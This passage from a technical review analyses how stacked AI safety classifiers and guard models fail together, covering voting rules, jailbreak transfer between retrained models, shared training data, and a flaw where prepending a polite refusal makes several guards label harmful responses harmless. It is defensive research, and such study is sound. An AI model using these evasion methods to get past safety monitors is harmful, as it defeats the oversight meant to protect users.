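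*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering 12 models and 224 programming problems. It compared the gain from majority voting with the gain expected if programs failed independently. Voting among three programs from one model achieved 27% of the expected gain, while voting among programs from different models achieved 44%. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. Mixing models helped, but no mixture was more reliable than the best model alone. The study left out the largest models, so newer ones may behave differently, but its comparison of one model with several is the closest software counterpart to comparing retrained copies with different designs.

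*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of pairs failing together less often than independence predicts. The study paired old human-written programs from a contest website with programs written by 14 AI models, and counted a failure only when both programs in a pair failed, as under the veto rule. On one problem, it compared pairs drawn from programs that failed on average once in 10,000 inputs. Pairing two human programs cut failures 168-fold, two AI programs 3,345-fold, and one of each 6,342-fold. All three fall short of the 10,000-fold cut that independent failures would give, but in some other groups of programs on this problem, the human–AI pairs did better than independence predicts.

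Human-written and AI-written programs tended to fail on different inputs. Before Almeida and colleagues discarded the less reliable programs, human programs failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 inputs, compared with about 2.5% for programs from commercial AI models. Drawing two programs at random from the combined pool gave only a 561-fold improvement, so the benefit came from requiring one program from each source. The most extreme figures are fragile, because a single fault can largely determine the result once few faulty programs remain. On another problem, human–AI pairs gave a 407-fold improvement, whereas independent failures would have given a 100,000-fold improvement.

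### The price in false alarms

If the two members of a veto stack have false alarm rates $f_1$ and $f_2$ and both flag a share $f_{12}$ of harmless inputs, the stack's rate is

$$f = f_1 + f_2 - f_{12}$$

If an input is flagged whenever either detector flags it, the combined false-alarm rate is at least the larger of the two detectors' rates and at most their sum. Two detectors with independent false alarms and a rate of 1% each have a combined rate of 1.99%, close to the 2% maximum. A fair comparison holds the combined rate fixed, so different detectors, whose false alarms overlap less, need higher thresholds than copies do, and each therefore misses more attacks.

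The cost depends on how the detectors' scores are distributed. Suppose that scores for harmless inputs and for attacks follow bell curves of equal width, and that one detector alone misses 10% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. With the total fixed at 1%, two such detectors perform as follows:

| Relation between the two detectors | Each misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 10% | 10% |
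| Independent misses and false alarms | 15% | 2.3% |
| φ = 0.5 for misses and for false alarms | 13% | 7.2% |
| φ = 0.5 for misses, independent false alarms | 15% | 8.7% |

Without the adjustment, the second row would show 1% and the last two 5.5%. Once the false alarm rates are equal, a partner with a φ of 0.5 for misses loses more than a third of its apparent benefit if its false alarms are correlated to the same degree, and about 70% if they are independent. The best partner disagrees with the first detector about attacks but agrees about harmless text. Operators therefore need to know the correlation between false alarms as well as the correlation between misses.

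### Veto, majority vote and average

Littlewood and colleagues call the veto rule "1-out-of-2" and illustrate it with a nuclear plant in which either of two systems can order a shutdown. A majority vote blocks an input only if more than half of the members flag it. A third option is to average the members' scores and apply one threshold to the result.

At fixed thresholds, a majority vote produces fewer false alarms than a veto but misses more attacks. If three independent detectors each miss 10% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless inputs, a veto misses 0.1% of attacks and flags 3% of harmless inputs, while a majority vote misses 2.8% of attacks and flags 0.03% of harmless inputs.

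Under a majority vote, different detectors can also do worse than copies of one detector. Suppose three types of attack each make up 5% of the total, and every detector catches everything else. The first detector misses types 1 and 2, the second misses 2 and 3, and the third misses 1 and 3. Each detector misses 10% of attacks, but the majority vote misses 15%, because each type gets past two of the three detectors. Three copies of any one detector would miss only 10%. Under a veto, the three different detectors would miss nothing, because one of them catches each type. Littlewood and Miller accordingly found a simple best allocation of designs for some veto stacks but none for two-out-of-three voting.

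Adding voters can also make a majority vote less reliable. Eckhardt and Lee showed that this happens on inputs where more than half of the possible versions fail. If 60% of versions miss an attack, a vote of three misses it 65% of the time and a vote of five misses it 68% of the time. A veto stack of three misses it 22% of the time, and one of five 8%. An attacker who looks for such inputs can make a large majority vote weaker than a single detector.

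The next table compares the rules for combining three independent detectors with the same bell-curve scores as before. Each rule is set to a total false alarm rate of 1%. An attacker has "beaten" a detector if the detector gives the attack the same score as an average harmless input.

| Rule | Attack made for none of them | One detector beaten | Two detectors beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 0.6% get through | 3.4% | 19% |
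| Majority vote | 0.1% | 4.1% | 100% |
| Average score | 0.004% | 1.2% | 66% |

Averaging is by far the best rule against untuned attacks, because it uses each detector's score as well as whether the detector raises an alarm. It loses that lead once the attacker has beaten two of the three detectors. It would do worse still if the attacker could push a beaten detector's score below that of ordinary text, since the low score would offset high scores from the others. The veto is the worst rule in the first column and the best in the last. A comparison of two stacks therefore has to use the same voting rule for both, and a rule chosen on a fixed set of attacks may be the wrong one against an attacker who adapts.

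### The effective number of voters

A common way to express correlation is to ask how many independent voters a group is worth. If $N$ voters' errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

Independent voters would have an average error with variance $\sigma^2/N$. Matching the two gives the effective number:

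$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches a ceiling of $1/\rho$. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to copies of one language model that bet on answers to questions in a simulated market. The copies sometimes disagreed because they sampled their answers partly at random, but their errors had a correlation of 0.70. Ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and going from 5 copies to 40 made no real difference. The correlation between different models was 0.40, so ten different models would be worth about 2.2 independent forecasters.

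The effective number suits a market or an averaged score, where members' errors partly cancel, but it is a poor guide to a veto stack, which fails only when every member misses. Suppose all retrained copies of a design miss the same 1% of attacks, whatever their seed, and each independently misses about 9.1% of the rest. Each copy then misses 10% overall, and φ between any two is only 0.09. By the formula, ten copies are equivalent to 5.5 independent detectors, which would jointly miss about three attacks in a million ($0.1^{5.5}$). The ten copies actually miss slightly more than 1%, over 3,000 times as many, and adding more copies can't bring the rate below 1%.

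## How alike are the failures of copies and retrained copies?

How much the misses of two retrained copies differ depends on how much training the copies share. That amount varies because developers build a language model in stages and can restart from any of them.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model starts from random weights and learns to predict text from a huge collection. The result is a base model. In the second stage, post-training, the developer fine-tunes the base model on example conversations, including some refusals. Developers build guard models in the same two stages. From closest to most distant, two models can be:

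1. exact copies, with the same weights
2. built on the same base model but fine-tuned separately
3. built on base models from separate pretraining runs on the same data
4. built on base models pretrained on different data
5. different in architecture as well

A developer who retrains a guard model will usually repeat only the fine-tuning, because it takes much less compute than pretraining. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) needed about 745 GPU-hours to pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model and about 30 to post-train one. They found that repeating only the post-training hardly changes which jailbreaks work.

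### 150 models and 3,212 jailbreaks

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of small base models trained on 25 data recipes. A recipe is a body of text with rules for filtering and mixing it. For each recipe, DataDecide has three models with 1 billion parameters that differ only in their pretraining seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text. Chang and colleagues post-trained each of these 75 models twice, on the same examples in a different order each time, for 150 models in total.

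They then sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public test sets and sampled 20 answers to each, nearly 10 million in all. The guard model WildGuard labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A prompt's success rate against a model is the share of that model's answers that were not refusals. If two models have the same weaknesses, their success rates rise and fall together across prompts, so the correlation $r$ between these rates measures how alike the weaknesses are.

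Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a success rate, so even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues measured how well each model agrees with itself. They correlated the success rates from its odd-numbered answers with those from its even-numbered answers, then adjusted the result upwards because each half contains only 10 answers. This gives the model's reliability, $\rho$. The corrected correlation between models $a$ and $b$ is

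$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Reliabilities were about 0.94 on the most closely studied recipe. Correcting for them raised the correlation between two models with the same base model from 0.930 to 0.984, and the correlation between models from different pretraining runs from 0.767 to 0.811.

The correction passed a good test. Chang and colleagues post-trained 12 models a second time with the same base model and seed, so that only technical details of the computation differed. The corrected correlation between the old and new versions was 0.9999.

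| What differs between the two models | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Only technical details of post-training | 0.9999 |
| Order of the post-training examples | 0.984 |
| Pretraining run, with the same seed | 0.844 |
| Pretraining run and seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining run, seed and data | 0.779 |

The first and third rows come from a single recipe, but that recipe's other results were close to the averages for all 25.

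A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. So as long as the post-training data stay the same, most of the difference a developer can get from retraining comes from a new pretraining run, and almost none comes from repeating only the post-training.

### What the difference is worth to a stack

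The formula for a veto stack needs φ for single yes-or-no outcomes, so these correlations can't be used in it directly. The main recipe's models failed to refuse about 49% of the time. Given that rate and how much their success rates varied between prompts, φ for single answers works out to about 0.45 for two models with the same base model and 0.37 for two from different runs. Even two answers from one model would have a φ of only about 0.46, because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

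A single model lets 49% of attempts through. If a pair of models refused whenever either one did, about 35% would get past a pair with the same base model and 33% would get past a pair from different runs, compared with 24% if the models failed independently. Most of the improvement over a single model comes from giving a somewhat random system a second chance to refuse. A classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same input wouldn't benefit from a second try.

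Chang and colleagues tested this rule on the prompts that matter most, which succeed at least nine times in ten. Pairs from different pretraining runs reduced the share of such prompts 1.28 times as much as pairs with the same base model did. The team had predicted 1.5 times. Using different runs did not detectably increase refusals of harmless prompts.

The difference between runs is much clearer when attacks are ranked. Of the 3,212 prompts, 1,212 combine one of 91 jailbreak templates with one of 300 harmful requests. The template that worked best against one model also worked best against another with the same base model in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 2% of the time on a model with the same base and 25% of the time on a model from another run. A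 developer who tests one copy may misjudge which attack is most dangerous to another.

But an attack can work without being the best one. Of the prompts that succeeded at least 90% of the time against one model, 75% also reached that rate against a model with the same base, 61% against one from a new run, and 59% against one pretrained on different data. About 22% of all prompts reached that rate against a typical model, so even 59% is far above what unrelated weaknesses would produce.

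### Reruns from the same seed

To find out whether sharing a seed makes models alike, Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed. The starting weights and the order of the text were identical, but GPU computations are not exactly repeatable. In a short test, the weights of such runs differed slightly after one step. By the end of full pretraining, the weights of the repeated runs were almost as far apart as those of runs with different seeds.

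The failures had diverged too. Failures in models from these same-seed runs correlated at 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on this recipe than to the 0.985 for models with the same base model. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the order of the text, made no detectable difference. So for a developer who wants retrained copies that fail differently, how early in training to start again matters much more than which seed to use.

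### Checking the labels by hand

WildGuard often mistook refusals for answers. It labelled 53% of responses as non-refusals, but a human audit put the figure at about 28%, so the success rates given above are too high. The errors could also distort the comparison, because models with the same base model write very similar responses, and WildGuard may mislabel them in the same way.

Two members of the team therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models, without knowing which model had written each answer or how WildGuard had labelled it. By their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.635 for models with the same base model and 0.479 for models from different runs. These figures are low partly because they rest on only three answers per prompt. The difference between them was 0.156, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294. WildGuard's labels for the same answers gave a difference of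 0.203. The pretraining run probably does have an effect, but the human labels give only a rough estimate of its size.

### Changing the safety examples

All 150 models learned to refuse from the same 110,800 safety examples. Chang and colleagues replaced these with the same number of examples from other public datasets and post-trained the main recipe's base models again. The pattern was almost unchanged among the new models, at 0.966 for the same base model and 0.788 for different runs.

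Chang and colleagues had predicted that two models with the same base model would still correlate at more than 0.811 if they had learned from different safety examples, but the correlation between the old and new sets was 0.558. They therefore limit their conclusion about pretraining runs to models with the same post-training.

The results also depend strongly on the source of the test prompts:

| What differs | All prompts | WildJailbreak prompts | Template prompts |
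|---|---|---|---|
| Only the order of post-training examples | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Pretraining run | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Safety examples | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Pretraining run and safety examples | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Most of the fall to 0.558 comes from the WildJailbreak column. WildJailbreak has separate training and test prompts, and the original safety examples included the training prompts while the replacements did not. Only the models trained on the original examples had therefore been trained on attacks much like those in the test. On the template prompts, changing the safety examples made slightly less difference than changing the pretraining run, and changing both made the most difference.

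New safety examples are also far cheaper than a new pretraining run. For a developer with a limited budget, they look like the better first step, although this evidence comes from one replacement dataset and three base models. (Safety classifiers often share training data, which a later section examines.)

### Why models with different data still fail together

Even when models were pretrained on different data, their failures correlated at 0.779 if they were trained on the same safety examples, possibly because some prompts are stronger than others whatever the model. A clever template may work on many models, and most models may recognise a blatant request for a weapon.

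Chang and colleagues tested this on the template prompts. For each model, they estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects. The remainder shows how much better or worse each combination of template and request did than its two parts would suggest. After the subtraction, the correlation between models trained on different data fell from 0.741 to 0.365, and the correlation between different runs on the same data fell from 0.772 to 0.421. For models with the same base model, it was still 0.946.

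So perhaps half of the similarity between distant models comes from templates and requests that are generally strong or weak. This estimate is rough because the subtraction also removes differences in which templates work best on each model. The remaining correlation of 0.365 means that models with different pretraining data share some weaknesses to particular combinations of template and request.

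The correlation is just as much of a problem for a stack when differences in prompt difficulty explain it. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, separately built versions fail together because some inputs are harder than others. An attacker can still use a generally strong template after an analysis subtracts its effect from the correlation.

Only about 0.4% of the prompts, or about a dozen, succeeded at least nine times in ten against every one of the 150 models. But an attacker with one of them would usually get past any small stack of these models.

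The figure of 0.779 also depends on the choice of prompts and data. For harmful requests with no jailbreak, the correlation between models trained on different data was higher, at 0.861. The 25 recipes also had much in common, since they came from five groups of datasets and many were filtered or mixed versions of the same text. The most unusual recipe kept only the 3% of documents that an automatic filter scored highest. Its models had a lower correlation with the others, at 0.647, but they were also the easiest to jailbreak, so they would be poor choices for a stack.

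### Different architectures

The 150 models share an architecture, so comparing them can't show how much a different architecture would help. Chang and colleagues also compared them with one outside model, OLMo 2 1B, which had nearly the same post-training. Its average correlation with their models was 0.636. Its correlation with the models trained on their main recipe was only 0.671, even though text from that recipe makes up most of OLMo 2's pretraining data. Something other than the data seems to separate them, perhaps the design or the length of training, but one outside model isn't enough to tell which.

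Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. They measured how similarly two models represent text, using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the activations at the last token, four-fifths of the way through the model's layers, and found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. If $G_a$ and $G_b$ are the sets of all such neighbouring pairs in models $a$ and $b$, the similarity is

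$$\frac{|G_a \cap G_b|}{|G_a \cup G_b|}$$

The measure is 1 if every prompt has the same nearest neighbours in both models, and 0 if no prompt has any in common. It works even when the two models have activations of different lengths, because it compares only the lists of neighbours.

Angell and colleagues then tested all 20 models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 attack methods to 313 harmful requests. They measured how well a prompt's strength against one model predicted whether it would succeed against another. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so low similarity did not guarantee protection. Similarity predicted transfer more closely among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The published version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, still treats both similarity and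 prompt strength as factors that shape transfer.

Someone choosing members of a stack could use this measurement to easily reject a pair of models that are too alike, since it requires no attacks. It can't establish that a pair is different enough. It also predicts only which attacks are likely to transfer, not the share of attacks that both models would miss.

Outside safety, models from different companies often make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. That is much higher than the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found between different models in their simulated market, so the task and the way of measuring errors matter. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.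 But the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically only 0.1 to 0.3.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers if they had the same developer, base architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more, so better classifiers may not fail more independently. However, the study measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two classifiers that choose only between "harmful" and "harmless" always agree when both are wrong, so this result doesn't establish how often they would fail on the same input.

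### From chat models to classifiers

Chang and colleagues found the effect of a new pretraining run in models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, the largest size they trained. Many guard models are several times larger, and pretraining several models of that size to compare them would be very expensive.

A more serious limit is that these models were refusing requests, not classifying them. A chat model has to recognise a harmful request and then refuse it, and an attack can interfere with either step, whereas a classifier only has to recognise the harm. Some evidence suggests that retraining also affects the two kinds of model differently. Chang and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the encoder BERT by Zhong and colleagues, in which a new fine-tuning seed changed the predictions more than a new pretraining seed did, the reverse of the pattern for refusals. One likely reason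 is that an encoder's added final layer usually starts from random weights, while the post-training seed in the 150-model study changed only the order of the examples. Copies of an encoder made by repeating only the fine-tuning might therefore differ more than the figure of 0.984 suggests.

Using different base models doesn't guarantee that classifiers will make independent errors either. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) fine-tuned several language models on the same financial texts and found widespread correlations between their classification errors. Classifying these texts is closer to a safety classifier's task than refusing requests is, but nobody was trying to fool the models.

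The 150-model study also used fixed jailbreaks, which Chang and colleagues took from public test sets and didn't adjust to any of the models. In the earlier predictions, $q$ concerns prompts that an attacker has adjusted until they beat one particular classifier, so the share of jailbreaks that carried over between models in this study, from 59% to 75%, doesn't measure it. Adjusted prompts could transfer less often if they exploit quirks of a single training run, or more often if the search finds weaknesses that most models share.

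## Where shared training data gives classifiers the same blind spots

In the 150-model study, changing the safety examples had a larger overall effect on which jailbreaks worked than repeating the pretraining did. Developers of safety classifiers might therefore make their models fail differently by training them on different examples. But many developers use the same examples, because a few organisations have published large collections and labelling a new one is expensive. Classifiers from different makers can also share a base model, a written definition of harm, or labels from the same large model.

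### Public datasets

One widely used collection is WildGuardMix, from the Allen Institute for AI. It has about 92,000 labelled examples, 86,759 of them for training. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) describe in *WildGuard* how they assembled the collection. They used the training examples to train WildGuard, the guard model that labelled the answers in the 150-model study.

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It reuses all 86,759 of WildGuard's training examples, which make up 68% of its training data. The rest comes from three other public datasets: BeaverTails, Aegis 1.0 and ToxicChat. WildGuard and GuardReasoner have different makers and base models, but an operator who stacks them gets two guards that both learned from those 86,759 examples.

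Datasets with different names can contain the same prompts. A common source is HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations from Anthropic. Meta built the English training data for Llama Guard 3 by having Llama 2 and Llama 3 answer HH-RLHF prompts, according to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*. WildGuardMix includes some HH-RLHF prompts, and BeaverTails contains modified versions of others, according to *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024). The overlap is only partial, because prompts from older human-written datasets make up about 11% of WildGuardMix's training examples, and Meta added other, unpublished data.

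Newer guards draw on the same sources. *ThinkGuard* (2025) describes a guard trained mainly on BeaverTails. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the gaming company Roblox used training prompts from public safety datasets for its own guard.

### Labels and text from the same large models

OpenAI's GPT-4 helped create WildGuardMix by writing harmless prompts that look harmful, extracting jailbreak tactics from real conversations, and labelling other models' responses. Rao and colleagues checked 500 of its labels against the majority view of human annotators. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 92% of the time on whether a prompt was harmful, but only 82% of the time on whether a response was. Not all of the remaining 18% are GPT-4's mistakes, since the human annotators of the test set agreed only moderately with each other. But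 if GPT-4 made any systematic mistakes, every guard trained on the dataset was trained on those mistakes.

Guards that reason need examples of reasoning, which large models also generate. GPT-4o generated them for GuardReasoner. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), an NVIDIA study, used DeepSeek-R1 to generate them for WildGuardMix and a newer dataset, Aegis 2.0. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B generated them for another NVIDIA guard, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* (2025).

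Using a different model to write the explanations adds less variety than it may seem to, because all three models were given the dataset's label and had to justify it even when it was wrong. *UniGuard* (2026) warns that generated training text can carry over biases from both the source datasets and the model that writes it.

### Base models and definitions of harm

Llama Guard 3, the largest GuardReasoner and NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter guard trained on Aegis 2.0 all use Llama 3.1 8B as their base model. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) lists the base models and training data of these and many other guards.

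| Guard | Maker | Base model | Known training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Mistral 7B | WildGuardMix |
| GuardReasoner 8B | National University of Singapore and others | Llama 3.1 8B | WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, Aegis 1.0, ToxicChat |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | HH-RLHF prompts, unpublished data |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 8B | Aegis 2.0 |
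| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | NVIDIA | Gemma 3 4B | Aegis 2.0, a dataset on staying on topic |
| BeaverDam | BeaverTails team | LLaMA 7B | BeaverTails |

One company's models can influence a guard in several ways at once. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model* describes a guard released in March 2026 and built on Google's Gemma 3 4B. A larger Gemma model wrote some of the responses in the guard's training data and labelled some of the synthetic examples.

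Annotators use a written definition of harm to decide what to flag, so two guards with the same definition have the same gaps in coverage even if both work as intended. Llama Guard 3 follows the hazard categories of the industry consortium MLCommons. Nemotron 3 uses the Aegis 2.0 categories, and so does its successor in standard use, according to NVIDIA's *nemotron 3.5 content safety*. *Safety Through Reasoning* notes that WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 both cover areas such as cybersecurity, hate speech and misinformation, but that Aegis 2.0 emphasizes social and political content more.

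### One design, three datasets

A study from October 2026 shows how much the choice of dataset matters. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trained one design of guard, always with Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, on three different datasets. Each figure below is an F1 score averaged over three seeds:

| Training data | Aegis test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
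|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

The training data made a large difference even though the base model and method were the same. Each version did best on the test that matched its training data, by 6 to 13 points. Some of this advantage comes from the datasets' different definitions, because a verdict that is correct under one dataset's rules can be an error under another's. The scores also don't show whether two versions miss the same prompts.

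These results also suggest that an operator could build a uniform stack by accident. Two other guards trained on WildGuardMix scored 88 and 89 on its test, so picking the guards that score highest on that test would probably mean choosing several with the same training data.

Classifiers may learn to recognise a dataset instead of an attack. If every prompt in a dataset is malicious, a classifier can label them all correctly by recognising the dataset's style. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that a simple classifier, using features from a language model's activations, could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Those features partly overlapped with the ones a safety classifier used to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The study does not claim that this overlap causes errors, but it traces most of the shortcuts it found to datasets with only one kind of prompt.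 Any two classifiers trained on such a dataset could learn the same shortcut.

### Refusals that always count as harmless

The clearest example of a flaw that several guards may have learned from their data concerns polite refusals. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled harmless. GuardReasoner's training data is almost as one-sided, with only 114 of its 19,750 refusals labelled harmful.

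The pattern follows from how developers build these datasets. They need both harmless and harmful responses to the same kinds of prompt, so they typically get the harmless ones from models that refuse and the harmful ones from models that comply. A refusal by itself is harmless, but a response can contain a refusal and still give dangerous instructions. WildGuardMix has no example of such a response, so a guard trained on it could learn that anything containing a refusal is harmless.

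Feng and colleagues tested this on nine guards from six families. They took responses that human annotators had judged harmful, 282 of them from WildGuardMix's test set, and added a polite refusal to the start of each without changing anything else. They tried three refusals on each response and counted a flip if the guard classified the original as harmful but at least one of the three altered versions as harmless. As a control, they repeated the test with three neutral sentences, one of them an unrelated fact about geography.

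| Guard | Training data | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | Mostly WildGuardMix | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Mostly WildGuardMix | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Largely undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Largely undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
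| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis 2.0 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The percentages are shares of all the harmful responses, including those the guard missed before any refusal was added. WildGuard caught 67% of the original responses, so it would still catch only about 30% if an attacker could choose the most effective of the three refusals. For the two guards trained on Aegis 2.0, a refusal had hardly more effect than any other added sentence.

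Fragments of a refusal flipped WildGuard's verdict much less often than complete refusals did, so the effect doesn't depend on a single word. Misclassifying the whole response as a refusal doesn't fully explain the effect either. Five of the guards also classify whether a response is a refusal. When a refusal flipped one of these guards' verdicts from harmful to harmless, the guard's other label also changed to "refusal" in only 19% to 66% of cases.

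The guards with undisclosed data were more vulnerable in other tests. On the Aegis 2.0 test set, adding a refusal to the end of the response flipped the verdict in 39% of cases for the smaller Llama Guard 3 and 24% for the larger one, compared with 59% for WildGuard. But Feng and colleagues placed neutral sentences only at the start of a response, so part of the effect at the end could come from adding any text there. Llama 2 and Llama 3 wrote the responses in some of Llama Guard 3's training data. If they often refused the harmful prompts, that data could have the same imbalance, but nobody outside Meta can check this without the labels.

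### Did the data cause the flaw?

Feng and colleagues say only that the results are "consistent with" the imbalance in the data. They compared guards that were already trained and grouped them by training data, so any other difference between the groups could also explain the results. For example, both resistant guards come from NVIDIA. The three guards most closely linked to the flawed data are also not independent cases, since GuardReasoner's training data includes WildGuard's.

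Base model and size are less likely explanations for the difference between the groups, because GuardReasoner 8B and Nemotron Safety Guard V2 share both, but refusals flipped 16.0% of cases for one and 5.6% for the other. Reasoning before the verdict doesn't explain the difference either, because each group contains some guards that reason first and some that don't.

It is also unclear what protects the guards trained on Aegis 2.0. Its makers added 5,200 harmless responses, written by Google's Gemma 2 27B, that explain the danger, offer other help or steer the conversation elsewhere. This variety may keep a guard from treating refusal as the main sign of a harmless response. But the additions include no harmful responses that contain a refusal, and Feng and colleagues don't report how many Aegis 2.0 has.

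A direct test would be to train the same base model on WildGuardMix with and without such examples, using several seeds for each version. If only the version trained without them was vulnerable, the data would be the cause.

Feng and colleagues repaired the guards without retraining them. They used up to 300 flipped cases per guard to find the internal components most involved in the error, then permanently switched those components off. This removed between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components in seven guards. The average flip rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4% on the WildGuardMix test, while the average F1 score on unaltered responses hardly changed. The rate also fell from 17% to 4% on BeaverTails, which was not used in the search. GuardReasoner improved least, with 11.7% for the small version and 8.5% for the large one. However, the repair may work less well on other wordings, because it was tested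 on the same three refusals used to develop it, and developers can only repair flaws they know about.

### Models from different developers err together

General-purpose language models from different companies also tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured this with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. There, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8, so most of the agreement above chance was present even between models that shared neither.

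Some models may be more closely related than their makers have disclosed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection.

The same study simulated a job market that works much like a veto stack. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked them at random. But some applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and good models should all reject them. Researchers therefore need to estimate how much good models would agree before they can decide whether these models agree too much.

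Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, base that estimate on accuracy. They start from an existing measure called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from their accuracies if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. For two classifiers with the same error rate, κ equals the failure correlation φ.

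Goel and colleagues changed the measure in two ways for questions with several options. Their version counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model assigns to each option instead of only its top choice. If $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to option $o$, the observed agreement on a question is

$$\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

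This is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each picked one at random according to its probabilities. The average of this chance over all questions replaces $c_{\text{obs}}$, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ changes to match.

They applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Results from a few models that use Mamba, an architecture different from the standard transformer, suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to prevent this.

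It is still uncertain why unrelated models err together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists overlapping internet text, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as possible reasons for the correlated forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but doesn't separate their effects. It found that the models were most biased on largely the same topics as human forecasters had been before ChatGPT existed. The models may therefore have picked up these biases from human writing in their training text, but the comparison covers only five topics.

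### How much agreement to expect

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) objects that estimates like these ignore how hard the questions are. Hard questions can make otherwise unconnected models fail together, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of independently written programs.

Jo and colleagues therefore estimated a difficulty for each question as well as an ability for each model. In their formula, the probability that model $j$ gets item $i$ right is

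$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

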